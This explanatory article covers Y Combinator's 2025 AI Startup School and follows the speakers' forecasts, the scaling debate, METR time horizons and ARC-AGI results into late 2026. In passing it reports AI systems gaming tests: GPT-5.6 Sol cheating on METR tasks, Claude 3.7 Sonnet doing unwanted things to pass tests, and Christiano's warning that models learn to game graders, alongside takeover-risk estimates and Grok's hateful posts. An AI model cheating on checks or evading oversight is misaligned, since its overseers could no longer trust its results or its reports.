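# Y Combinator's AI Startup School, June 2025: what the speakers claimed and how it was received

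## What AI Startup School was and how its talks became public

AI Startup School was a free conference on artificial intelligence that the American startup investor Y Combinator held in San Francisco on 16 and 17 June 2025. The audience was computer science students and recent graduates. The speakers included the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, a co-founder of Anthropic, and well-known researchers such as Andrej Karpathy and François Chollet. Y Combinator later put the talks online.

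Y Combinator has backed young companies in groups it calls batches since 2005. Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, was a founder in the first batch and later ran the firm. Garry Tan, who runs it today, interviewed him at the event. The firm offers the same terms to every company it accepts. According to Nathoo's *The Y Combinator Deal*, it invests $500,000 for 7% of the company, plus a further stake whose size depends on the price that later investors pay. The company does not have to reach any milestone first.

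An investor on those terms benefits from meeting promising founders before anyone else does, and the conference brought many of them together in one building. Y Combinator's *Join us at AI Startup School* promised 2,000 "hand-picked" undergraduates, graduate students and recent graduates in AI and related technical fields. Applicants without a relevant degree could qualify if they had built products with users, published papers or made major contributions to open-source software. Entry was free, and Y Combinator offered up to $500 towards each attendee's airfare. If all 2,000 had claimed the full amount, the firm would have paid $1 million, which is what it invests in two startups.

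Y Combinator had run a similar event the year before. *Join us at Startup School 2024 in San Francisco* (2024) advertised a free afternoon of founders' stories for students, with Altman among the speakers. The 2025 event lasted two days and brought in people building the most advanced AI systems, but its recruiting purpose was still plain. The description of one recorded talk, preserved in Lifeboat Foundation's *Andrew Ng*, ends with links for applying to Y Combinator and finding a job at a startup.

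Some of the speakers also had a commercial interest in the audience. In the transcript that The Singju Post published, Altman calls it the best time in the history of technology to start a company, asks the students not to build another general chat assistant, and suggests a store inside ChatGPT that would send users to their products. Companies that build on OpenAI's models are its customers, so he was encouraging people to build on what he sells, though that doesn't make his forecasts wrong. By contrast, Jordan Fisher, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how to make AI systems behave as intended, asked whether anyone should be starting a company at all just then, according to Y Combinator's *Every AI Founder Should Be Asking These Questions*.

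The number of people who attended is uncertain. Kumar (2026), one of about 26 Brown University students who went, writes in *Providence To San Francisco* that 2,500 people were invited. Tan twice told Altman on stage that 3,000 people were in front of him. Y Combinator held a second edition, Startup School 2026, and MENA Startup Digest's *Y Combinator's Startup School 2026 Draws More Than 6,000 AI Founders* (2026) reports the firm's statement that it was more than three times larger than the first. That would put the 2025 attendance at around 2,000, which fits Kumar's figure if some of the people invited didn't come. Tan's figure is harder to reconcile with the others, and as host he may have been giving a round number.

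### The terms the speakers took for granted

Most of the talks concerned large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers instead of rules written by a programmer. It learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write code and use tools.

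The first and largest phase of that learning is pretraining. The model is given a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment, and the training software adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. After an enormous number of rounds, the model has picked up grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of them improve its predictions. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, such as writing a program, and something scores the result, perhaps by running the program against a set of tests. Training then strengthens whatever led to good scores. Karpathy's shorthand, in a post reproduced in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025), is that pretraining supplies knowledge and the later phases supply habits. By June 2025 companies were using reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning models", which work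 through a problem at length before answering. Altman told the students that startups had only begun to build for these models in the previous month.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. While a chatbot replies to a question about a bug, a coding agent opens the files, changes them, runs the tests, tries again if they fail, and then proposes a fix.

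Speakers also loosely used two other terms for what AI might become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work. Tan, however, described agents to Altman as "sort of level three AGI", borrowing from OpenAI's five-level scale and treating AGI as a matter of degree. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds people. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, Tesla and SpaceX, defined it as AI smarter than any human at anything. A predicted date for either means little unless the speaker says which definition they are using.

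### The programme

| Speaker | Day (June 2025) | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 16 | Conversation | OpenAI's origins and products; advice to founders |
| Jared Kaplan, Anthropic | 16 | Talk | Scaling and the road to human-level AI |
| François Chollet, Ndea | 16 | Talk | The ARC Prize and how to reach AGI |
| Fei-Fei Li, computer vision researcher | 16 | Conversation | AI that understands three-dimensional space |
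| John Jumper, Google DeepMind | 16 | Talk | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and AI in science |
| Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity | 16 | Talk | An AI web browser |
| Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI | 16 or 17 | Talk | Building products faster with AI |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 16 or 17 | Conversation by video link | Superintelligence, space travel, useful engineering |
| Andrej Karpathy, Eureka Labs | 17 | Keynote | How LLMs change software |
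| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | 17 | Conversation | Microsoft's bets on AI and quantum computing |
| Chelsea Finn, robotics researcher | 17 | Talk | General-purpose robots |
| Jordan Fisher, Anthropic | 17 | Talk | Founding a company when AGI may be near |
| Heads of Cursor, Replit and Windsurf | Not stated | Not stated | Their AI coding tools |

The dates of the talks come from Y Combinator's descriptions of the recordings. Its podcast feed, under the name Y Combinator, gives dates for most of the 16 June speakers and for Finn, who spoke on the 17th. Copies of its other descriptions, in Lifeboat Foundation's *Sam Altman* and Metacast's *Satya Nadella* (2025), give the dates of those two conversations, and the video description from Y Combinator (2025) dates Karpathy's keynote to the 17th. Y Combinator gives two dates for Ng's talk, the 16th in the podcast feed and the 17th in the video description.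 Musk must have spoken by the 17th, because Benzinga's *Elon Musk Shares Best Advice With AI Engineers, Do This…* (2025) quoted him that day. The same report confirms that he spoke remotely.

The sessions listed in the table as conversations were friendly. Tan opened by thanking Altman "for all the inspiration" and said he was preaching to "the room of the converted"; both men have led Y Combinator. Musk's interviewer described the audience as 18 to 25 years old and full of leading AI researchers, according to the Chinese transcript in Roger's Note's *Elon Musk:數位超級智慧、多行星生命、如何發揮作用* (2025). Musk replied that he preferred the word "engineers".

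Those who wrote about the event mostly enjoyed it. Kumar describes a crowd that filled a warehouse on a San Francisco pier, and says most people he spoke to agreed with him that Karpathy's keynote was the best of the conference. In *YC's First AI Startup School*, the blogger fedecarg found Kaplan more measured and more concerned with safety than Musk. These writers were enthusiasts, and Y Combinator had picked the audience for its commitment to the field, so their impressions are weak evidence of how sceptics would have received the arguments.

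On the Monday night, Cluely, a startup that advertised its app as a way to "cheat on everything" and had no funding from Y Combinator, tried to throw a party for the event's attendees outside the firm's offices. Futurism reported that so many people turned up that the police dispersed them.

### From the hall to YouTube

Y Combinator had said that the recordings would appear "over the next few weeks". Before the video of Karpathy's keynote came out, attendees posted photographs of the slides, notes and an unofficial transcript. A summary, *Andrej Karpathy Keynote at YC AI Startup School*, is still public on the note-taking service Circleback. Shawn Wang, who had not been invited, joked that the talk might be out of date before the video arrived, and reconstructed it for the newsletter Latent Space. He collected every tweet about the talk that he could find, used the better note-takers' posts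 to work out the order, and published the result on 17 June, the day of the keynote.

Y Combinator then brought forward the video's release. Its recording of the keynote, *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), runs just under 40 minutes and is dated 19 June, two days after the talk. Musk's and Altman's conversations came next, and Roger's Note had a Chinese version of Musk's by 23 June. Nadella's followed on 25 June, Li's on 1 July and Chollet's on 3 July, and those of Ng, Srinivas, Jumper and Finn came out over the next three weeks. Kaplan's talk did not appear until 29 July, six weeks after he gave it. The podcast app Castamatic lists some sessions, including Fisher's, with even later dates.

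For a while, most people knew the event through other people's summaries, some of which were imprecise. Benzinga took its Musk quotations from the news site Mashable and opened with his story of hanging around the lobby of the browser company Netscape, too shy to speak to anyone. A summary by fedecarg quotes Altman as saying "Our AI models are ahead of the products we've built with them." In the transcript, Altman makes the same point in quite different words, describing a "product overhang" between what models can do and what anyone has built with them.

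The official recordings can also mislead, because Y Combinator opened them with trailers. Altman's trailer runs together a remark about the founding of OpenAI, a prediction of "unimaginable super intelligence" in 10 or 20 years, and the line about the best time to start a company, which come from three separate answers far apart in the conversation. Tan had asked him what excited him most "looking ahead 10 to 20 years", so the prediction's time span came from the question. Musk's recording also opens with his forecast, before the applause that welcomes him. Anyone who watched only the first minute of each recording would have heard when both men expected superintelligence but little of their reasoning.

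Altman and Musk did not appear on stage together, so they did not have to defend those dates against each other. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 85 people had put the chance of a joint appearance at 25% (*Will Sam Altman and Elon Musk be on the stage together*, 2025). The speakers at AI Startup School disagreed on three questions, but their disagreements are visible only when separate sessions are compared.

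One question was when superintelligence will come and how dangerous it will be. Musk expected it in 2025 or 2026, while Altman spoke of a decade or two. Another was whether scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, leads to human-level AI. Kaplan thought it was leading there, while Chollet thought something else was needed. The last was how much work people can hand over to agents. Altman already compared them to very junior employees who can work alone on a task for a short while. Nadella spoke as the head of a company that sells such tools to businesses. Karpathy wanted a person to check the output and keep the AI under close control.

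## Musk and Altman on when superintelligence will come and how dangerous it is

Musk said superintelligence was very close. It might arrive in 2025, he said, and if it didn't, it would surely arrive in 2026. He had just said that the most advanced AI systems would certainly invent new technologies and, he hoped, discover new physics. The Chinese transcript in Roger's Note contains no argument for the date. His interviewer didn't ask for one and moved on to how the world could turn superintelligence into abundance.

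The closest thing to evidence in Musk's talk was his account of how quickly xAI built its computing centre in Memphis. The company wanted to train on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips together. Suppliers told it to allow 18 to 24 months, but Musk thought it had to finish in six to stay competitive. So xAI took over a disused appliance factory, rented generators because the site had a tenth of the electricity it needed, and rented about a quarter of the mobile cooling equipment in the United States. By June 2025 the centre held about 230,000 chips. This is good evidence that computing power can grow faster than suppliers expect, but it doesn't show when superintelligence will come, because nobody knew how much computing power that would take, or whether more of it would be enough (the question on which Kaplan and Chollet disagreed). Musk also said training data was an obstacle, because companies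 had nearly run out of good human writing and it was tricky to check machine-made data against reality.

Altman predicted that in 10 or 20 years, "unless something goes hugely wrong", the world will have "unimaginable super intelligence", which he didn't define. In The Singju Post's transcript, he mostly extrapolated from recent progress. He recalled that GPT-3, which OpenAI had opened to developers five years earlier, "could barely write a sentence". He said the models of June 2025 had PhD-level intelligence in most areas, and he expected progress to continue at the same rate for another five years. He thought some scientific work remained, but not much. After that, the job was to build enough infrastructure and find out what people wanted from the technology.

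He expected energy to eventually limit how much intelligence the world could have, and wondered how much power people could generate on Earth before the chips heated the planet too much and had to go into space. He also said growth could speed up if companies built the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way and those robots then ran the mines, ships and factories that make more robots. He was most excited about science. He thought nearly all lasting economic growth comes from new discoveries, along with institutions good enough to develop and share them, so AI that made discoveries faster would have effects that compound.

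Six days before the conference, Altman published an essay on his blog, *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), which sounds more urgent than the talk. It declares that the takeoff has started and that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence. It says that agents capable of real cognitive work arrived in 2025, that systems that can work out novel insights will probably arrive in 2026, and that robots that can do tasks in the real world may follow in 2027.

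Taken together, the talk and the essay put Altman much closer to Musk than "10 or 20 years" and "next year" suggest. Tan introduced the longer time span in his question, and Altman didn't say that superintelligence would take that long. Musk, however, was predicting by when the first system would reach superintelligence.

### How people received the forecasts

Nobody on stage pressed either man. After Altman discussed superintelligence and science, Tan asked about his interest in fusion power. The written coverage of Musk's talk was no more probing, and Benzinga led with the Netscape story. Podex's *Digital Superintelligence, Multiplanetary Life, and How to Be Useful ft. Elon Musk*, an online summary, turns the talk into six pieces of business advice. Under the fifth, it reports the date and the one-in-ten chance of annihilation, then tells readers to find one place where their own product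 rewards a comfortable answer over a true one. That is an odd use of such a warning, but it suits an event for people who wanted to start companies.

TechCrunch's *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year* (2025) was more critical of the essay. It contrasted Altman's forecast with the doubts of researchers, including Thomas Wolf, the chief science officer of the AI company Hugging Face. Wolf had argued that great discoveries begin with great questions, and that AI systems of the time could not ask them.

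### What happened to the dates

Musk made much the same forecast before and after Startup School. Fortune's *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (2024) reported that in April 2024 he expected AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and noted that his forecasts are often premature. At Davos in January 2026, just after that date had passed, he said that AI smarter than any human might come by the end of the year and would come "no later than next year", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. In all three forecasts, the latest date he gave was between one and a half and two years away, and it moved two years later in the 21 months between the first and the third.

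His other remarks in 2026 don't suggest that he thought the line had been crossed. Fortune (2026) reported that around the start of February he called Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, "Just the very early stages of the singularity". On stage in San Francisco he had explained that people use the word "singularity" because they can't know what comes after it, which makes it hard to say what would count against him. His comments on xAI's own products are easier to check. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reports that when someone asked him on X in September how close the coming Grok 4.8 would be to AGI, he answered that AGI would be Grok 5. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that in November he said Grok 4.8 would fall short of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, though Grok 5 might overtake it within months.

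Musk's definition of superintelligence, smarter than any human at anything, is very hard to meet because a single exception rules a system out. A system that outdoes every mathematician but plans a building project worse than a good site manager doesn't qualify. If "anything" includes physical work, today's systems are even further from meeting the definition. At Davos, Musk said that Tesla's humanoid robots were doing simple tasks in its factory and that he hoped to sell them to the public by the end of 2027.

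In parts of intellectual work, though, AI has come very near the bar or passed it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof's construction is completely new. That is a novel insight by any ordinary standard, and Altman had forecast one for 2026 in his essay. It doesn't quite address Wolf's doubt, since people had posed the question that the AI answered.

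Musk seems to have pushed back the date for the broad version of his claim. In July 2026 he told The Economist that in about five years AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence, and that there would then be nothing it couldn't do better than people, "apart from being human perhaps" (transcript in *Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). The second part of that forecast is close to the definition he gave the students, but the date is now around 2031. His forecast for AI that outdoes humanity as a whole has changed less, since he had already put it at 2030 or 2031 at Davos.

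Other forecasters have been moving in Musk's direction. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, tracks a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the middle estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, from late 2029 to mid 2028. A later update shortened the group's timelines slightly again. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is the closest of these milestones to Musk's.

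Two founders of Google DeepMind gave dates that autumn for something less demanding than superintelligence. Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By "minimal" he means a system that can do the intellectual tasks an ordinary person can do. Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is whether a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity.

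With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Musk's "surely" looks wrong. His earlier forecast for the end of 2025 was wrong too, and two misses are a reason to trust his latest date less. But if the AI Futures Project is about right, he will have missed by a year or two, which would be a smaller error than concluding from Altman's "10 or 20 years" that there was no hurry.

### How dangerous they thought it was

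On stage Musk agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that there was perhaps a 10 to 20% chance of annihilation, and added that this left an 80 to 90% chance of a great outcome. That follows only if every future in which humanity survives is a great one. He gave no reason to believe that and did not say how he had arrived at the number. In Riyadh he had put the risk at 20%, according to heise online's *Musk warns*.

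Musk's mood has changed more than his arguments. In July 2025, while presenting Grok 4, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. A year later he told The Economist that the risk was "not zero" but that he had decided to look on the bright side. When the interviewer asked whether he still put the risk at 10 to 20%, he responded by talking about the heat death of the universe. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* remarked that his choice to be optimistic "conveniently serves his own interests", which seems fair, since his companies build both AI and robots.

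Musk told the students that he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots for years because he didn't want to make *The Terminator* real. Then he decided that both would come whatever he did, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. If he is right, staying out would prevent nothing and give up influence, but taking part can still change how soon they arrive. His own record is the best evidence of that. In the July 2026 interview he said that he had helped to create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic had then split off from OpenAI, and that all this had accelerated AI, which "wasn't really my intention".

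Musk also argued that competition would make AI safer. He expected five to ten very advanced systems, perhaps four of them American, so he did not think any single AI would take control. This addresses the fear that one company or machine will end up with all the power, but it doesn't show that people would stay in charge of the systems. Musk said the systems would probably both do research and attack one another. By July 2026 he thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years, and compared their position to that of chimpanzees.

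Rivalry helps more if the rivals check each other. Musk has since proposed that leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, get a week or two to inspect each other's new models before release and report any dangers to the American and Chinese governments. He was building on Hassabis's proposal for an industry body to test models, and he told The Economist he would talk to Altman if he had to. Competitors have the skill to find faults in each other's models and a motive to report them, but they also have a motive to exaggerate. A week or two is also not long to examine a system that may be more capable than the people inspecting it.

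Musk's most emphatic point was that strict adherence to truth, even when it is politically incorrect, matters more for AI safety than anything else. His intuition was that an AI becomes very dangerous when people force it to believe false things. He had reached this view through engineering. He called mathematics and physics strict judges, and said a rocket built on wishful thinking doesn't fly. In his view, a powerful AI with false beliefs would likewise make bad decisions, and more power would make those decisions worse.

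Knowing what is true doesn't determine what an AI aims at. An AI with harmful aims pursues them better if its beliefs are accurate, just as a fraudster is more dangerous the more he knows about the victim's savings and fears. Musk partly concedes this, since he also asked the students for AI that loves humanity and has empathy for it. In StationLM's *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*, he adds curiosity and a sense of beauty to truth. He didn't tell the students how to train an AI to have these aims and tastes.

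xAI's own chatbot soon provided an awkward test. On 8 July 2025, three weeks after the conference, Grok attacked Jews in posts on X and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, describes how xAI deleted most of the worst posts and said that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. In a longer statement on 12 July, xAI apologised and blamed a change to the software around the model, which had been live for 16 hours. The change had brought back old instructions. They told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, and so it had echoed extremist users.

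xAI had made truth-seeking its central aim, yet a few lines of instruction were enough to make Grok write things that were false as well as hateful. Musk's defenders can fairly say that Grok failed because it copied the people around it instead of pursuing truth. But telling a model to be blunt doesn't make it accurate. The episode is weak evidence about superintelligence, though it does show that a system can behave very differently from its developer's stated principles.

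A better argument for Musk's view depends on honesty more than on accurate belief. If developers train a model to say things it has good reason to think false, because the false answer is more acceptable, they teach it that its reports may differ from its conclusions. When they later ask about its plans or whether it cheated on a test, they have less reason to trust the reply. An honest AI could still have bad aims, but its overseers would have a much better chance of finding out in time. On this reading, truth comes first because the other safety work relies on it.

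In his talk, Altman mentioned danger in only one clause, "unless something goes hugely wrong". In his essay, he puts solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI to act on what people really want over the long term, ahead of making superintelligence cheap and widely available. His example of failure is the social media feed, which is very good at keeping people scrolling but bad at serving what they would choose on reflection. He expressed a similar concern in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, a recording from October 2025, where he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about AI deliberately taking over.

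Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, starts from a similar fault but reaches a much darker conclusion. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reports that he told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A model can do this without anyone forcing a false belief on it, since it does better the more accurately it understands the world, including its graders and what they fail to check. Training for honesty is the natural remedy, but a grader can reward only answers that look honest, so Christiano's worry also applies to the better version of Musk's argument.

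## Kaplan and Chollet on whether scaling leads to human-level AI

Jared Kaplan and François Chollet both spoke on 16 June and drew opposite conclusions about scaling from the same decade of results. Kaplan, a physicist and Anthropic's chief science officer, thought more computing power was leading smoothly to human-level AI. Chollet thought bigger models had mostly got better at things covered by their training data. Both had a stake in the answer, since Anthropic sells models made by scaling and Chollet's laboratory, Ndea, is building an alternative.

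### Kaplan's case for scaling

In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* (2025), Kaplan said that training has two phases, pretraining and reinforcement learning, and that both improve predictably as developers use more computing power. He attributed progress to researchers finding a simple way to make AI better and "turning that crank", not to their suddenly getting smarter.

His evidence on pretraining came from a paper he wrote with colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured a model's loss, a number for how badly it predicts the next fragment of text, and found that loss falls as a power of the computing power used in training:

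loss ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

With an exponent near 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. A hundred times as much cuts the loss by 21%, and halving it takes 2^20 times as much, or about a million. Small reductions in loss therefore require large increases in computing power, but the trend held over many orders of magnitude, and Kaplan expected a trend with that record to continue for a long time.

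Kaplan cited reinforcement learning research by Andy Jones, who worked alone with perhaps a single graphics chip. Jones trained models to play Hex, a board game simpler than Go, and found that their playing strength rose in straight lines as he added computing power. Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the result is weak evidence about work in which quality is hard to define. Kaplan recognised the difficulty, saying that it is easy to reward code that passes its tests and much harder to reward a good joke or good taste in research.

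Kaplan thought the ingredients still missing were "relatively simple". He said AI needed organisational knowledge, the kind of context someone has after years at a company, and memory to keep track of its progress on a long task. He also wanted finer oversight, with AI models that can judge subtle work and supply rewards where a simple test can't. Beyond these, he mostly wanted harder tasks and more kinds of data, extending to robotics.

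A student asked whether developers would have to pay people to label data for every other field until they reached AGI. Kaplan replied that in the worst case they would do something like that, building more and longer tasks and training on all of them. He hoped for a cheaper way, in which one model supervises another as it works. Without such supervision, he said, training an AI to become a professor could mean waiting six or seven years to see whether it gets tenure.

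Asked what would convince him that the scaling trend was breaking down, Kaplan said he would first suspect a mistake in the training, because that had so often been the explanation. This is a sensible habit for an engineer, but it makes the claim hard to refute. The scaling law also predicts only loss, so Kaplan needed something else to connect lower loss with useful work.

### Time horizons

For that he turned to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. For each agent, it then fitted a curve showing how the chance of success changed with task length. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%.

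A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

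METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a one-hour horizon in early 2025 would reach an eight-hour working day after three doublings, or 21 months, in late 2026. Reaching a 40-hour week would take 5.3 doublings, or about 37 months, until spring 2028. Kaplan extrapolated the trend further, to tasks that take months and years and then to millions of models doing the work of whole organisations. He said such a group might make 50 years of progress in theoretical physics in days or weeks.

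Another student asked Kaplan why steady, slow gains in loss should produce exponential growth in time horizons. Kaplan said he didn't know, but suggested that self-correction might explain it. An agent gets stuck when it makes a mistake that it can't notice and fix, so catching a few more mistakes could double the length of the tasks it can complete. Simple arithmetic supports this explanation. If an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of work, it has an even chance of working for 69 minutes without one. If the risk falls to 0.5%, the figure is 138 minutes. Each halving of the risk doubles the horizon, so a steady percentage fall in mistakes produces exponential growth. However, mistakes may not fall in step with loss, and Kaplan said that his own account was "just words" compared with the measured trend.

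Progress has since been faster than he extrapolated. On 26 June 2026 METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's time horizon as about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. But doubling every seven months from one hour would have given about five hours by then, so even the lowest figure is more than twice his forecast. That fits better with the doubling every four months that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) says may have begun in 2024.

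METR is also running out of long tasks. Only five of the 228 in its suite take people 16 hours or longer, and since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR timed were new to the project, as a freelancer would be. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though from very different starting points, and agents did worse on messier tasks. Sol's cheating shows that oversight, Kaplan's third ingredient, is still missing. On stage, he had described the same fault in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes went so far to pass tests that it did things its users didn't want.

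### Chollet's case for adaptation

Chollet would call much of this progress skill, meaning the ability to handle familiar challenges. He reserves "intelligence" for dealing with problems nobody has prepared you for. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compared skill to driving on an existing road network and intelligence to building a new road. He traced the two ideas to founders of AI research. Marvin Minsky wanted machines to do tasks that people do, while John McCarthy wanted them to solve problems without preparation. If developers had to build training tasks for one kind of work after another, which is Kaplan's worst case, the resulting systems would meet Minsky's standard but not McCarthy's.

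Chollet had published a test of the difference, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, or to continue a line until it hits a wall. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Because each puzzle has its own rule, remembering earlier answers doesn't help much. People consistently score above 95%, according to The Decoder.

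Chollet put the growth in LLMs' scale after 2019 at roughly 50,000-fold, yet GPT-4.5 scored only about 10% on his puzzles. If scale here means computing power, such an increase should cut the loss by about 42% under Kaplan's law. So the models could become much better at predicting text, as Kaplan had found, while barely improving at the puzzles.

Scores jumped once developers turned to test-time adaptation, a shift Chollet dated to 2024. An ordinary LLM applies what it learned in training without changing as it answers. A system using test-time adaptation changes itself or searches for a solution while it works on the problem, for example by writing out and testing a long chain of reasoning, generating candidate programs, or briefly retraining on the puzzle's own examples. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing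 power. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Chollet did not think the work was finished. ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor, requires the solver to combine several rules. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports the model's result from April 2025. Ordinary people averaged 60%. Chollet blamed an imbalance between two kinds of abstraction. The first is recognising things that look or sound alike, as when a person knows a face at once, and deep learning does this very well. The second is finding the same structure in things that look different, as when a programmer sees that two unrelated tasks can use the same sorting routine. He thought that planning, mathematics and programming depend on the second kind, and that deep learning is poor at it.

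Chollet proposed combining deep learning with program search, which builds a small program for each new problem out of reusable pieces. With 100 pieces and ten steps, there are 100^10 possible programs, too many to try. If a neural network could narrow each step to three plausible pieces, about 59,000 programs would remain, and a computer can test those quickly. The system, which Ndea was trying to build, would also add any useful new piece to a shared library to make later problems easier.

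The Decoder presented the talk sympathetically and included no critics. getAbstract's *François Chollet* (2025) summarized it as saying that scaling up models and data can't produce general intelligence by itself. Both summaries make the break with scaling sound more complete than it was, because Chollet's evidence was about pretraining, and o3 had needed much more computing power to raise its score from 75.7% to 87.5%.

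### Whether reasoning models refute Chollet

The two men meant different things by scaling. Kaplan included reinforcement learning, the phase that produced the reasoning models, while Chollet argued against relying on ever larger pretraining. Reasoning models can therefore count as a success for both. By June 2025 Chollet had accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks. They still disagreed on whether scaling up such models would be enough or AI needed the separate system for program search that Ndea wanted to build.

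For a while the evidence favoured Chollet. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run the benchmarks, said more specifically in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that AI reasoning was still "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". On this view, a model reasons well about what its training covered and badly about anything else.

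ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, was a good test of that. It puts an AI into a simple grid game without telling it the rules or goal, and compares the number of actions it takes with the number people need on their first try. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave the two models scores of 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% on its standard set-up and 99.9% on another.

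The later scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* for the first two benchmarks and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, for the third.

| Benchmark | What the AI has to do | Scores by mid-2025 | Scores in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Find the rule behind a few example grids | GPT-4.5 about 10%; o3 up to 87.5% | GPT-6 Astra 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Combine several rules | GPT-4.5 0%; o3 about 3% | GPT-6 Astra 95.0% |
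| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn an unexplained game by playing it | Not yet released | Claude Fable 5.2 81.2% (standard set-up); GPT-6.2 Astra 100% (with its developer's memory features) |

The gap between the two set-ups' scores started an argument. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other also preserves its hidden reasoning from move to move and condenses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the benchmark supports the lower figure. That figure is the right one for comparing companies, because every model gets the same treatment. But the higher figure is the better guide to what the whole system can do, because the extra features are not specific to these puzzles, and a person playing a game also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago.

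It also suggests that Kaplan was right about memory. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the memory features and 35.2% without them. OpenAI had already noticed the effect in Sol and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

But Astra's method looks a lot like what Chollet had asked for. It turned each game into a compact set of symbols and rules, invented a shorthand for tracking objects, and planned its moves in that shorthand. When testers gave it a place to run code, it wrote small libraries for particular games, including search algorithms and planners. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had got similar behaviour from earlier models by making them write each game's rules as a program, check it against what happened, and use it to plan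 their moves. Those models reached about 99% on the public games without being retrained.

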